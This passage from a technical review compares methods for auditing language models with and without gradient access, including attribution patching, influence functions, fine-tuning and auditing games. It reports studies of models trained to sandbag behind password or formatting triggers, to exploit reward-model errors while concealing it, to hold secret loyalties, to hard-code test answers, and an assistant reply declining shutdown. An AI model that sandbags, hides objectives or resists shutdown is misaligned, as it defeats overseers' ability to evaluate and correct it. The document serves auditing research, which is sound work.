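*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this replaces one forward pass per connection with a small, constant number of forward and backward passes. In the small network, it also shows that the error of 3 comes from the connection between x₁ and the first unit. The contribution of x₁ to that unit changes by 2·(0 − 2) = −4, and the gradient at the unit's input is 3, so the estimate is −12. The true effect is −9, because the unit cannot go below zero. The estimate of −2 for the connection to the second unit is correct.

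### Errors in attribution patching and their remedies

Estimates for large models can be much less accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared edge scores with the results of actual patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The scores overestimated the effects about twofold. Nanda found that the method worked well for small pieces of a model, such as the outputs of attention heads, and badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

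Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error for the five components that mattered most in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The models had between 124 million and 9 billion weights. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects and exceeded 40% on all five tests of factual recall. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% on two simpler tasks and 53% on factual recall.

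Saturation is a common cause of misleadingly small gradient scores. An attention head uses softmax to divide its attention among tokens, and when nearly all of it goes to one token, a small change has almost no effect, even though fully replacing the activation may still redirect the head. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. Another fix is to average the gradient at points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this variant, which corrects scores that are small only because the gradient is near zero at the starting point.

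Cancellation is harder to spot. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and a relevant component looks negligible. Kramár and colleagues run an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When a layer carries one of two opposing effects, blocking it exposes the other. An 80-layer model needs 80 extra backward passes, still far fewer than millions of patches.

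A more general correction uses the second derivative, which measures how the gradient itself changes. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, the corrected estimate is

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, and flag components with high scores. In one test on a small model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In another test, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

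The correction works much better on some tasks than on others. On Llama 3.1, five small steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% when the model had to work out which of two people received an object, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. In one test on a smaller model, a single large step more than doubled the error. The method also assumes that the function is smooth. In the small network, the second derivatives at (2, 1) are all zero, so the reliability score for the first input would be a perfect 0 despite the error of 3. The assumption is more reasonable for the many language models that use smooth alternatives to relu.

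These remedies need different kinds of access, which affects what an auditor should request. The second-derivative correction runs a backward pass through the gradient calculation, which an interface that only returns gradients may not support. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different set of backward rules, so it needs an interface that accepts custom rules. By contrast, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) needs only ordinary attribution scores and some real patches, which it uses to estimate the systematic errors in the scores. This is promising because a few components can account for most of the error. In the paper's test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of it.

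Whatever correction auditors use, they should confirm the highest-scoring components with activation patching. This removes false alarms but does not find components that the estimates missed, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect missed there.

### Attribution graphs

An auditor can know that an attention head matters without knowing what it contributes, because one head can do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's computation in terms of features, as a sparse autoencoder does. Its tool, a cross-layer transcoder, uses features to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token position separately. Training the transcoder requires recordings of the MLPs' inputs and outputs, but no backward pass through the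 audited model.

The researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to aₛ. If the two hidden units of the small network were features, the edges from x₁ and x₂ into the first unit would be 2·2 = 4 and −1·1 = −1. They add up to 3, the value the unit receives. The edges from the two units to the output would be 9 and 3, which add up to 12.

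Edges add up this neatly in a language model only because the backward pass treats several quantities as constants. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the MLP outputs, the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each token) and the denominators used to normalise activations, which makes the path between any two features linear. In practice, researchers detach attention patterns and denominators from the software's record of the computation, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. An interface that returns only ordinary gradients is therefore not enough.

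In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed into features for their first letters, which fed into the answer, "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and so cannot explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

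A graph can reproduce the model's output exactly for its prompt and still describe the wrong mechanism. The error terms guarantee the match, but without them the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the model only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by strengthening or weakening features in the real model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. They also prune each graph, which typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by a fifth.

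An auditor can read the finished graph without seeing the gradients. To check it, they also need permission to change activations. The graph still contains sensitive information, since dividing an edge's value by the activation of its source gives w(s→t), which combines weights of the model and the transcoder.

### Fine-tuning

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts every weight w to reduce a loss L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

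The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose the small network should output 11 instead of 12 for (2, 1), and the loss is ½(f − 11)². The gradient is then (6, 3) for the weights into the first unit, (2, 1) for those into the second and (3, 3) for the two outgoing weights. With η = 0.01, one step changes the first weight from 2 to 1.94 and the others in proportion to their gradients, which lowers the output to 11.33. The step also affects inputs not used in the training, lowering the output for (1, 1) from 5 to 4.61 and for (0, 1) from 1 to 0.96.

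Auditors use fine-tuning to look for what Casper and colleagues call harmful dormant capabilities. A model may refuse to answer dangerous questions, or deliberately do badly on a test, even though it has the relevant knowledge. If training on a few examples sharply improves its answers to questions that the examples don't cover, it probably had the knowledge already. To check that the training didn't teach it something new, the auditor can train a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If fine-tuning doesn't reveal a harmful capability, that is weak evidence of safety, because different examples or longer training might have revealed one.

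Fine-tuning can also show how well safeguards survive modification. Tlaie and Farrell propose comparing a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after adapting it to a new task. The comparison matters if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal the weights.

A fine-tuning service does not have to disclose gradients. But if it screens out harmful training examples, it would block some of the most informative tests. The auditor may need an exemption from this screening and a guarantee that the fine-tuned model runs without additional filters.

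### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They estimate how a measured quantity f, such as the log-probability of a particular reply, would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is all the weights, ∇f and ∇L are weight gradients, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. If two examples push the weights in similar directions, training on one also changes the model's output on the other. In the fine-tuning step above, the weight gradients of the small network's output at (2, 1) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 39, while those at (2, 1) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 4. Multiplying these by the learning rate of 0.01 gives the predicted side effects of 0.39 and 0.04. The inverse matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for how much a weight change in each direction would raise the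 loss on the rest of the training data.

For a model with 52 billion weights, the matrix H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*) nevertheless applied the method to a model of that size by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from much smaller ones. They also computed each training passage's gradient once and reused it for dozens of queries, or used word overlap to select passages in advance.

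In one test, they examined an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passages were related to the reply in meaning. The top one was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal faces being left behind by its crew. This suggests the reply imitated stories about similar situations, which matters to an auditor trying to work out whether a statement reflects a goal.

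Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and used only the weights in the MLP layers. They also analysed pretrained models, although the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. More fundamentally, influence functions often fail to predict what retraining without an example would do. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which never happens with large models. The method instead approximates a small adjustment that accommodates the example while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs.

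In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the relevant passages. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then selected cases that only the model with the full data got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the kind they had removed. The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the result was at most 30%, although a keyword search found them perfectly.

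The results for facts were worse, with a maximum of 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may still have contributed to what the model learned, so the low scores don't prove that the method failed, but they do mean that an auditor shouldn't treat a highly ranked passage as the source of a claim. Larger models may behave differently, but the evidence is mixed. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports poor results from two influence methods on a model with 2.8 billion weights, in a test with only 400 training passages. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

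The choice of f can help find relevant examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a concept, such as an "evil" trait, instead of on the loss for a reply. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds them more directly, while the standard approach tends to return examples that share generic content with the query.

The auditor needs the influential passages and their scores, but not the weight gradients, each of which contains one number for each weight involved. The calculation also requires the training data, which a developer may guard as closely as the model. An auditor who has the data can run a keyword search without gradients, and should run one for comparison even when gradients are available.

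### Searching for inputs that cause failures

An auditor who wants to know whether a model can fail in a certain way can treat the question as an optimisation problem. They choose a quantity F that is high when the failure occurs and a set S of permitted inputs, and look for

max F(x), with x in S

The input gradient guides the search. In the small network, the gradient is (7, −2), so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases the output. If each input may change by at most 0.1, the new input is (2.1, 0.9), and the output rises from 12 to 12.9. With a language model, the gradient can only identify promising changes to the text, and forward passes are needed to check which ones work. Some searches use activation gradients to change the activations instead of the input. These searches can reveal weaknesses even if no one has yet found a text that triggers them.

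An auditor does not need to see the gradients if the developer runs the search for inputs that make the model fail and returns the ones it finds. Anyone who can query the model can easily check those inputs by entering them. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding white-box attacks is stronger evidence that a model is robust, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. If the developer runs the search, the auditor should specify the method, the objective and the computing budget.

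A search can also fail because of gradient masking, where something hides the useful gradient. Suppose a filter on the small network raises an alarm whenever the output exceeds 12.5. The alarm is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A search that starts its backward pass from the alarm therefore can't tell which direction to move, even though the change to (2.1, 0.9) would still set off the alarm. A probability very close to 0 or 1 causes a similar problem because its gradient is almost zero.

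Masking is likely if the gradient-guided search finds nothing but a search without gradients, or an attack developed on another model, succeeds. Another sign is that larger permitted changes don't make the search more successful. The usual remedy is to start the backward pass from an earlier, smoother quantity, such as the score that the filter compares with its threshold. An auditor who is allowed to start only from the system's final decision cannot do this, so the access agreement should cover the logits and any internal filter scores.

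### Analyses of the weights themselves

A model's weights determine its behaviour on every input, while gradients and activations describe its behaviour only on particular inputs. In the small network, both outgoing weights are positive and relu never produces a negative number, so the output can never be negative, which no number of tests could prove. The weights into the first unit also show that it is off whenever x₂ is at least twice x₁.

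Such proofs are rarely feasible for large language models, but researchers can look for connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the connections between transcoder features directly from the weights. Many were hard to interpret because the weights also link features that have little to do with each other in practice, but the approach helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

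Auditors can also compare the weights of two versions of a model to see which layers an update changed, or add random noise to the weights and check whether a suspiciously poor test score improves. For many of these analyses, the developer can run the auditor's code and return only the results. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights is enough to confirm that a model has not changed since the audit.

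### Methods sorted by access

The table assumes that the developer runs any backward pass correctly and returns the result listed under minimum access. On that assumption, none of the established methods requires the auditor to see a gradient. However, auditors developing a new method usually need to inspect intermediate values to find out why something does not work.

| Method | Minimum access | Must the developer disclose gradients? | Audit question |
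|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Queries | None used | Does the model misbehave in these situations? |
| Reading the reasoning | Raw chain of thought | None used | What reasoning does the model write before it acts? |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities or logits | None used | How likely is a specific rare reply? |
| Linear probe | Activations for labelled examples | None used | Do the activations contain information about a chosen concept? |
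| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | None used | Which concepts are active, including unexpected ones? |
| Logit lens | Activations and the output matrix, or the top-ranked tokens | None used | Which tokens rank highest partway through the model? |
| Steering | Permission to add to activations | None used | Does a concept in the activations affect behaviour? |
| Activation patching | Permission to read and replace activations | None used | Which components cause the difference between two outputs? |
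| Activation oracle or NLA | Answers from a finished tool | No, but building one usually means training a copy of the model | What do the activations represent, in ordinary language? |
| Saliency map or integrated gradients | One score per token | No | Which parts of the input affect the output? |
| Attribution patching, including edges | One score per component or connection | No | Which components or connections should the auditor test exactly? |
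| Attribution graph | The finished graph, and permission to change activations to check it | No | Through which steps did the model produce this token? |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to submit training examples and query the altered model | No | Does the model have hidden abilities, and do its safeguards survive modification? |
| Influence functions | Scores and the matching training passages | No | Which training data contributed to this behaviour? |
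| Gradient-guided failure search | The inputs found, and queries to confirm them | No, unless the auditor runs the search outside the developer's systems | Is there an input that causes this failure? |
| Weight analysis | Results of code that runs on the weights | None used in most cases | What holds for every input, and what changed between versions? |

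## What is lost when gradients are withheld

If a developer refuses to run any backward passes for an auditor, the auditor can estimate gradients from forward passes, use slower tests instead, or do the gradient work on another model. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much computation most of these workarounds need. It is harder to establish whether auditors miss problems when they lack gradients. Researchers study this by planting a flaw in a model and checking which auditors find it.

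### Finite differences

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one number at a time and measure the effect. For the i-th of n numbers, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ (F(x + σeᵢ) − F(x)) / σ

where σ is a small step and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In the small network at (2, 1), raising x₁ by 0.01 changes the output from 12 to 12.07, and raising x₂ by 0.01 changes it to 11.98. Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives 7 and −2, the exact gradient.

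An auditor who can edit a model's activations but has no gradients can estimate them by finite differences, changing one number in the activations slightly and rerunning the model to see how the output changes. Each number takes one extra forward pass. If a language model's activations are 8,192 numbers wide, the gradient at a single site (one token at one layer) takes 8,192 extra passes, or 16,384 if the auditor steps in both directions for better accuracy. One backward pass gives the gradient at every site. In a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, finite differences would take about 655 million passes to do the same, even stepping in only one direction.

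An auditor without gradient access might still be able to estimate the gradient at a single site, since 8,192 passes with a 1,000-token prompt process about 8 million tokens. But a search for failures needs a new gradient after every step, so 500 steps would process about 4 billion tokens.

The step size also matters, because interfaces round their results. If the small network's interface rounded to one decimal place, a step of 0.01 would return 12.1 and 12.0, and the estimates would be 10 and 0. With a step of 0.5, it would return 15.5 and 11.0, and the estimates would again be 7 and −2. A step can also be too large. Lowering x₁ by 2 switches off the first relu, which changes the first estimate to (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5.

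Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a worst-case bound on the length of the total error:

error ≤ √n · (Lσ/2 + 2ε/σ)

Here ε is the largest possible error in an output, and L limits how fast the gradient changes. The first term grows with the step and the second shrinks, so the best step is σ = 2√(ε/L), which gives an error of at most 2√(nLε). If the outputs are made 100 times more precise and the step is adjusted to match, this bound falls by a factor of 10.

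All this assumes that the auditor can add small amounts to activations or embeddings. An auditor who can send only text can delete or replace a word and see how the output changes. This directly tests how much the word matters, but the change is large and does not give a gradient.

### Random directions

An auditor can also change all the numbers at once, by random amounts z:

ĝ = z · (F(x + σz) − F(x − σz)) / 2σ

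This takes two forward passes no matter how many numbers there are. In the small network, the output changes at a rate of 7 − 2 = 5 along the direction z = (1, 1), so the estimate is (5, 5). Along z = (1, −1), the rate is 9 and the estimate is (9, −9). The two estimates average to the true gradient, (7, −2), but each alone is inaccurate.

When an auditor estimates a gradient from N random directions in n dimensions, the average squared error is about n/N times the squared length of the gradient, so the estimate gets worse as n grows. To reduce the typical error to half the gradient's length at a site of width 8,192, the auditor needs 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 directions. At two forward passes per direction, that is 65,536 passes, eight times as many as one-sided finite differences need. *ConMeZO* (2025), which proposes a way to choose better directions, reports that the variance of the estimate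 grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage over finite differences in the standard optimisation problems they studied.

Random directions are more useful for improving a model gradually, when no single estimate has to be accurate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used them to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion weights. On a model with 13 billion weights, the paper's method, MeZO, beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks. On another task it reached only 69.6%, against 83.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. MeZO took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625, but each step was faster and needed far less memory. On a model with 30 billion weights, it used half as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning.

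MeZO works on models with billions of weights, although classical theory suggests it should be far too slow at that size. Malladi and colleagues argue that, after pretraining, the loss is sensitive to changes in relatively few directions, and that MeZO's speed depends on this number rather than the number of weights. MeZO can also train a model directly on its accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

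However, MeZO shifts the model's weights randomly at every step. A developer who permits this has little reason to refuse ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore mainly helps when the developer's system has too little memory for backward passes.

### Patching without gradients

Finite differences are rarely worthwhile for identifying which components matter. An auditor could use them to imitate attribution patching by moving each activation a small part of the way towards its value on another input, but this takes one forward pass per component. Replacing each activation completely takes the same number of passes and gives the exact answer.

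The difficulty is choosing what to patch. The earlier example of 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 1,000 tokens has 5.12 million combinations. An auditor can narrow the search by starting with large groups:

- Patch each whole layer, which takes 80 passes.
- Patch each of the 64 heads in the five most important layers, which takes 320.
- Patch each of the 1,000 positions for the ten most important heads, which takes 10,000.

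The total is 10,400 passes, about 500 times fewer than patching everything. But if two heads in a layer have opposite effects, patching the whole layer may show no effect, and the auditor will miss both. Sampling components at random avoids this problem, but a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular combination.

### Working on another model

Auditors can compute any gradient on an open-weight model and hope that the results carry over to the closed model. This works best for finding inputs that cause failures, because the auditor can check with one query whether an input found on the open model also makes the closed model fail. If it doesn't, the auditor learns little, since the closed model may have different weaknesses.

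Findings about a model's internals are less likely to transfer to other models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) notes that SAE features are generally not comparable between models. Comparisons of behaviour can also mislead. In the same study, conducted for UK AISI, auditors used an open-weight Llama model as a reference when judging whether other models were hiding their abilities. They expected prompts to improve honest models' scores by similar amounts, but different models responded to different prompts.

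Open-weight models are more useful for developing and debugging a method. The auditor can then send the finished code to the developer, who runs it on the closed model and returns the scores. This gives the same results as direct access but makes trial and error slow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) needed several rounds of filtering to make the output of their interpretability tools usable, and set aside 12 models for this work. An auditor who can submit code only once or twice cannot adjust a tool this way.

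The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the code unchanged on the right model and returned all the results. Running the same code on an open-weight model and comparing the two sets of scores would catch mistakes in the developer's set-up, but it would not show which closed model the developer used. To check that, the auditor can confirm some of the scores through patching, if the interface permits it.

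### Hidden objectives and deliberate underperformance

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

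The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it is sometimes taken to be. The successful teams used techniques including SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. None of these requires a backward pass through the audited model, so the game does not show how much gradients contributed.

UK AISI's study comes closer because its rules at first excluded gradients. In it, Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights, imitated one with 8 billion on most tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges, and only when the descriptions of its software tools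 were not indented by two spaces. The other three models did not sandbag, but two were given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could query the models and read activations, but could not train the models or use gradient-based information. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Linear probes for deception had given Cedar clearly raised scores, but double negatives triggered false alarms in other models, and the auditors did not trust the probes.

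In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question, then checked whether its score improved on the rest of the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But they wrongly changed their minds about Oak, and finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models. They had run out of time to fine-tune Oak on the cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers did this later, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

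Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, and a fine-tuning service could have made that possible without showing the auditors any gradients. Fine-tuning also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the auditors had both extra time and extra access in the second phase. They used their new access for fine-tuning, so the game did not test gradient attribution.

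After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which needs no backward pass. Noise may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score with noise was on average 9% above the original score on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and 4% above it on tasks where they performed well. The difference was too inconsistent to identify sandbagging reliably.

### Modifying the model

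*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for the value of tests that change a model. The study covered 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained with the aim of removing hazardous knowledge. Five of its tests changed only the input, and six changed activations or weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input-based test.

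UK AISI then contributed private tests that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these tests on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract, even if the model's users will never be able to modify it. The estimate may be too cautious, because fine-tuning may recover some knowledge that no practical prompt could. The evidence is also limited to one family of models.

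Two of the five input-based tests used gradients to guide their search, so the comparison doesn't separate audits with gradients from audits without them. Fine-tuning still did better than those two because it changes the weights. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights and needs no backward pass here, was also informative, and its results correlated with those of UK AISI's private tests.

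### Better prompts and better information

In AuditBench, the largest improvement came from better prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

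With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools all worked from outputs:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text with no chat format, reached 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, reached 51.6%.

These figures depended on a second AI model that generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat. The agent often failed to use them, and did not try text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

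Output-based tools can still require special permission. Text completion and user sampling need control over the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, which many chat interfaces do not offer. An auditor with limited negotiating power may gain more by asking for this control than by asking for gradients.

The benchmark's white-box tools read or changed activations, and none gave the agent gradients. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. In one case, SAEs raised the number of investigations that detected hostility to AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16,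 but two of the output-based tools reached 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. SAE features pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. An agent could also fail to use gradient scores. The agent in the study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models may use such tools better. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, one of the stronger white-box tools in AuditBench, have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

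Knowing what to look for can also matter more than extra access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a secret loyalty to a particular party. Five output-based techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model was loyal to. These results do not show that gradients would have revealed the loyalty, because a gradient search also needs a target, and an auditor who does not know the beneficiary would struggle to choose one.

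Output-based auditing can find most planted flaws in small models when queries are plentiful. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra audited models that predicted the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. It could run calculations on any number of predictions, with a time limit on each calculation. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

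For two neural networks without flaws, Liu and Yang also gave the AI auditor the weights, from which it could have calculated gradients. With the weights, the auditor's simplified versions of the networks explained 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% with queries alone. A complete set of finite differences for 25 inputs takes only 25 extra queries, so gradients save far fewer queries here than they would in a language model.

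All these studies are limited because the researchers usually planted the behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave traces that a naturally occurring flaw would not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### A direct test of gradients

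In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested gradients while holding almost everything else constant. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts like the car's price, age and brand. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. They trained some copies to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some to give no explanation.

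For every method, an AI agent saw the same ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. The agent wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and a second AI model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
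|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP scores, from modified backward rules | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, gradient and RelP scores worked better than the ten decisions alone by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each average. The advantage was clearer when the researchers checked whether the agent had named the right facts. On a combined measure of wrong and missing facts, where 100% is perfect, RelP raised the agent's result from 61.6% to 78.4% for models without explanations. The agent often identified the right facts but got the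 thresholds wrong.

To find out why gradients helped, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined each tool's scores. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP scores and 19% in gradient scores, but at most about 2% for the SAE and logit-lens methods. The SAE and logit-lens scores depended mostly on which fact was present, whether or not the model used it.

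Circuit tracing and the ranked SAE features also use gradients but did not reliably help, so a backward pass alone was not enough. The agent saw only one score per token and one per fact, never the gradients themselves.

Two other results suggest that auditors can partly compensate for missing gradients. First, a conventional program that searched through possible rules using only the ten decisions scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. This was about the same as plain gradients, but the program was given the form of the rule in advance. Second, with three cases instead of ten, RelP led by about 10 points when explanations were missing or false, and this lead shrank as the agent saw more cases.

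Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer for an auditor who already has the input, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, the auditor's prediction accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor can already predict every answer, I is zero and gradients cannot improve the predictions, though they may still help explain the answers.

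The experiment probably overstates the advantage of gradients in one respect, because the agent could not choose its cases. A real auditor could take one case and change each of the ten facts in turn, a rough finite-difference method that takes about ten extra queries. The experiment may also understate the advantage, because a real prompt has far more than ten parts that could matter, and nobody labels them in advance. The model was also small, and the rules were artificial.

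### What a better experiment would need

Pando isolates the effect of gradient scores, but only on one artificial task. The other studies here changed several kinds of access at once or did not test gradient tools. A stronger experiment would randomly assign auditors to four levels of access to the same large models. The first group would get outputs, token probabilities and free choice of queries. The second could also read and change activations, the third would also receive attribution scores, and the fourth would receive full gradients. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the value of running backward passes, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the value of disclosing the full gradients.

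Every group would need the same time, computing budget and information about the model's training. Backward passes would have to count towards the budget, since auditors without them could use that compute for more patching or prompts. The researchers would also have to test fine-tuning separately, so that its effect would not be confused with that of gradient scores.

The models should include flaws planted by several training methods, and some should have no planted flaw so that the researchers can measure false alarms. False alarms can be frequent even when detection is excellent. In Liu and Yang's study, the AI auditor reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed the check, although most of those were real features of the model that fell below the threshold.

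The experiment would also have to be large. If gradients raised the success rate from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,560 independent audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having every group audit the same models would reduce that number. Human teams would struggle to run so many audits, but AI agents could. AuditBench already ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, though 16 investigations of one model provide less information than one investigation each of 16 models.

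## Serving gradients through a remote interface

An auditor who uses gradients without holding the weights needs the developer's machines to run the backward pass. Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not allow this. NDIF's *The Fabric* notes that their users can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or change the computation in between. NDIF runs an interface that returns gradients, but only for models with public weights.

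### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can let people use a trained model without giving them a copy. The developer runs the model on its own servers, decides who may do what with it, and can withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous, which it couldn't do if it had released the weights.

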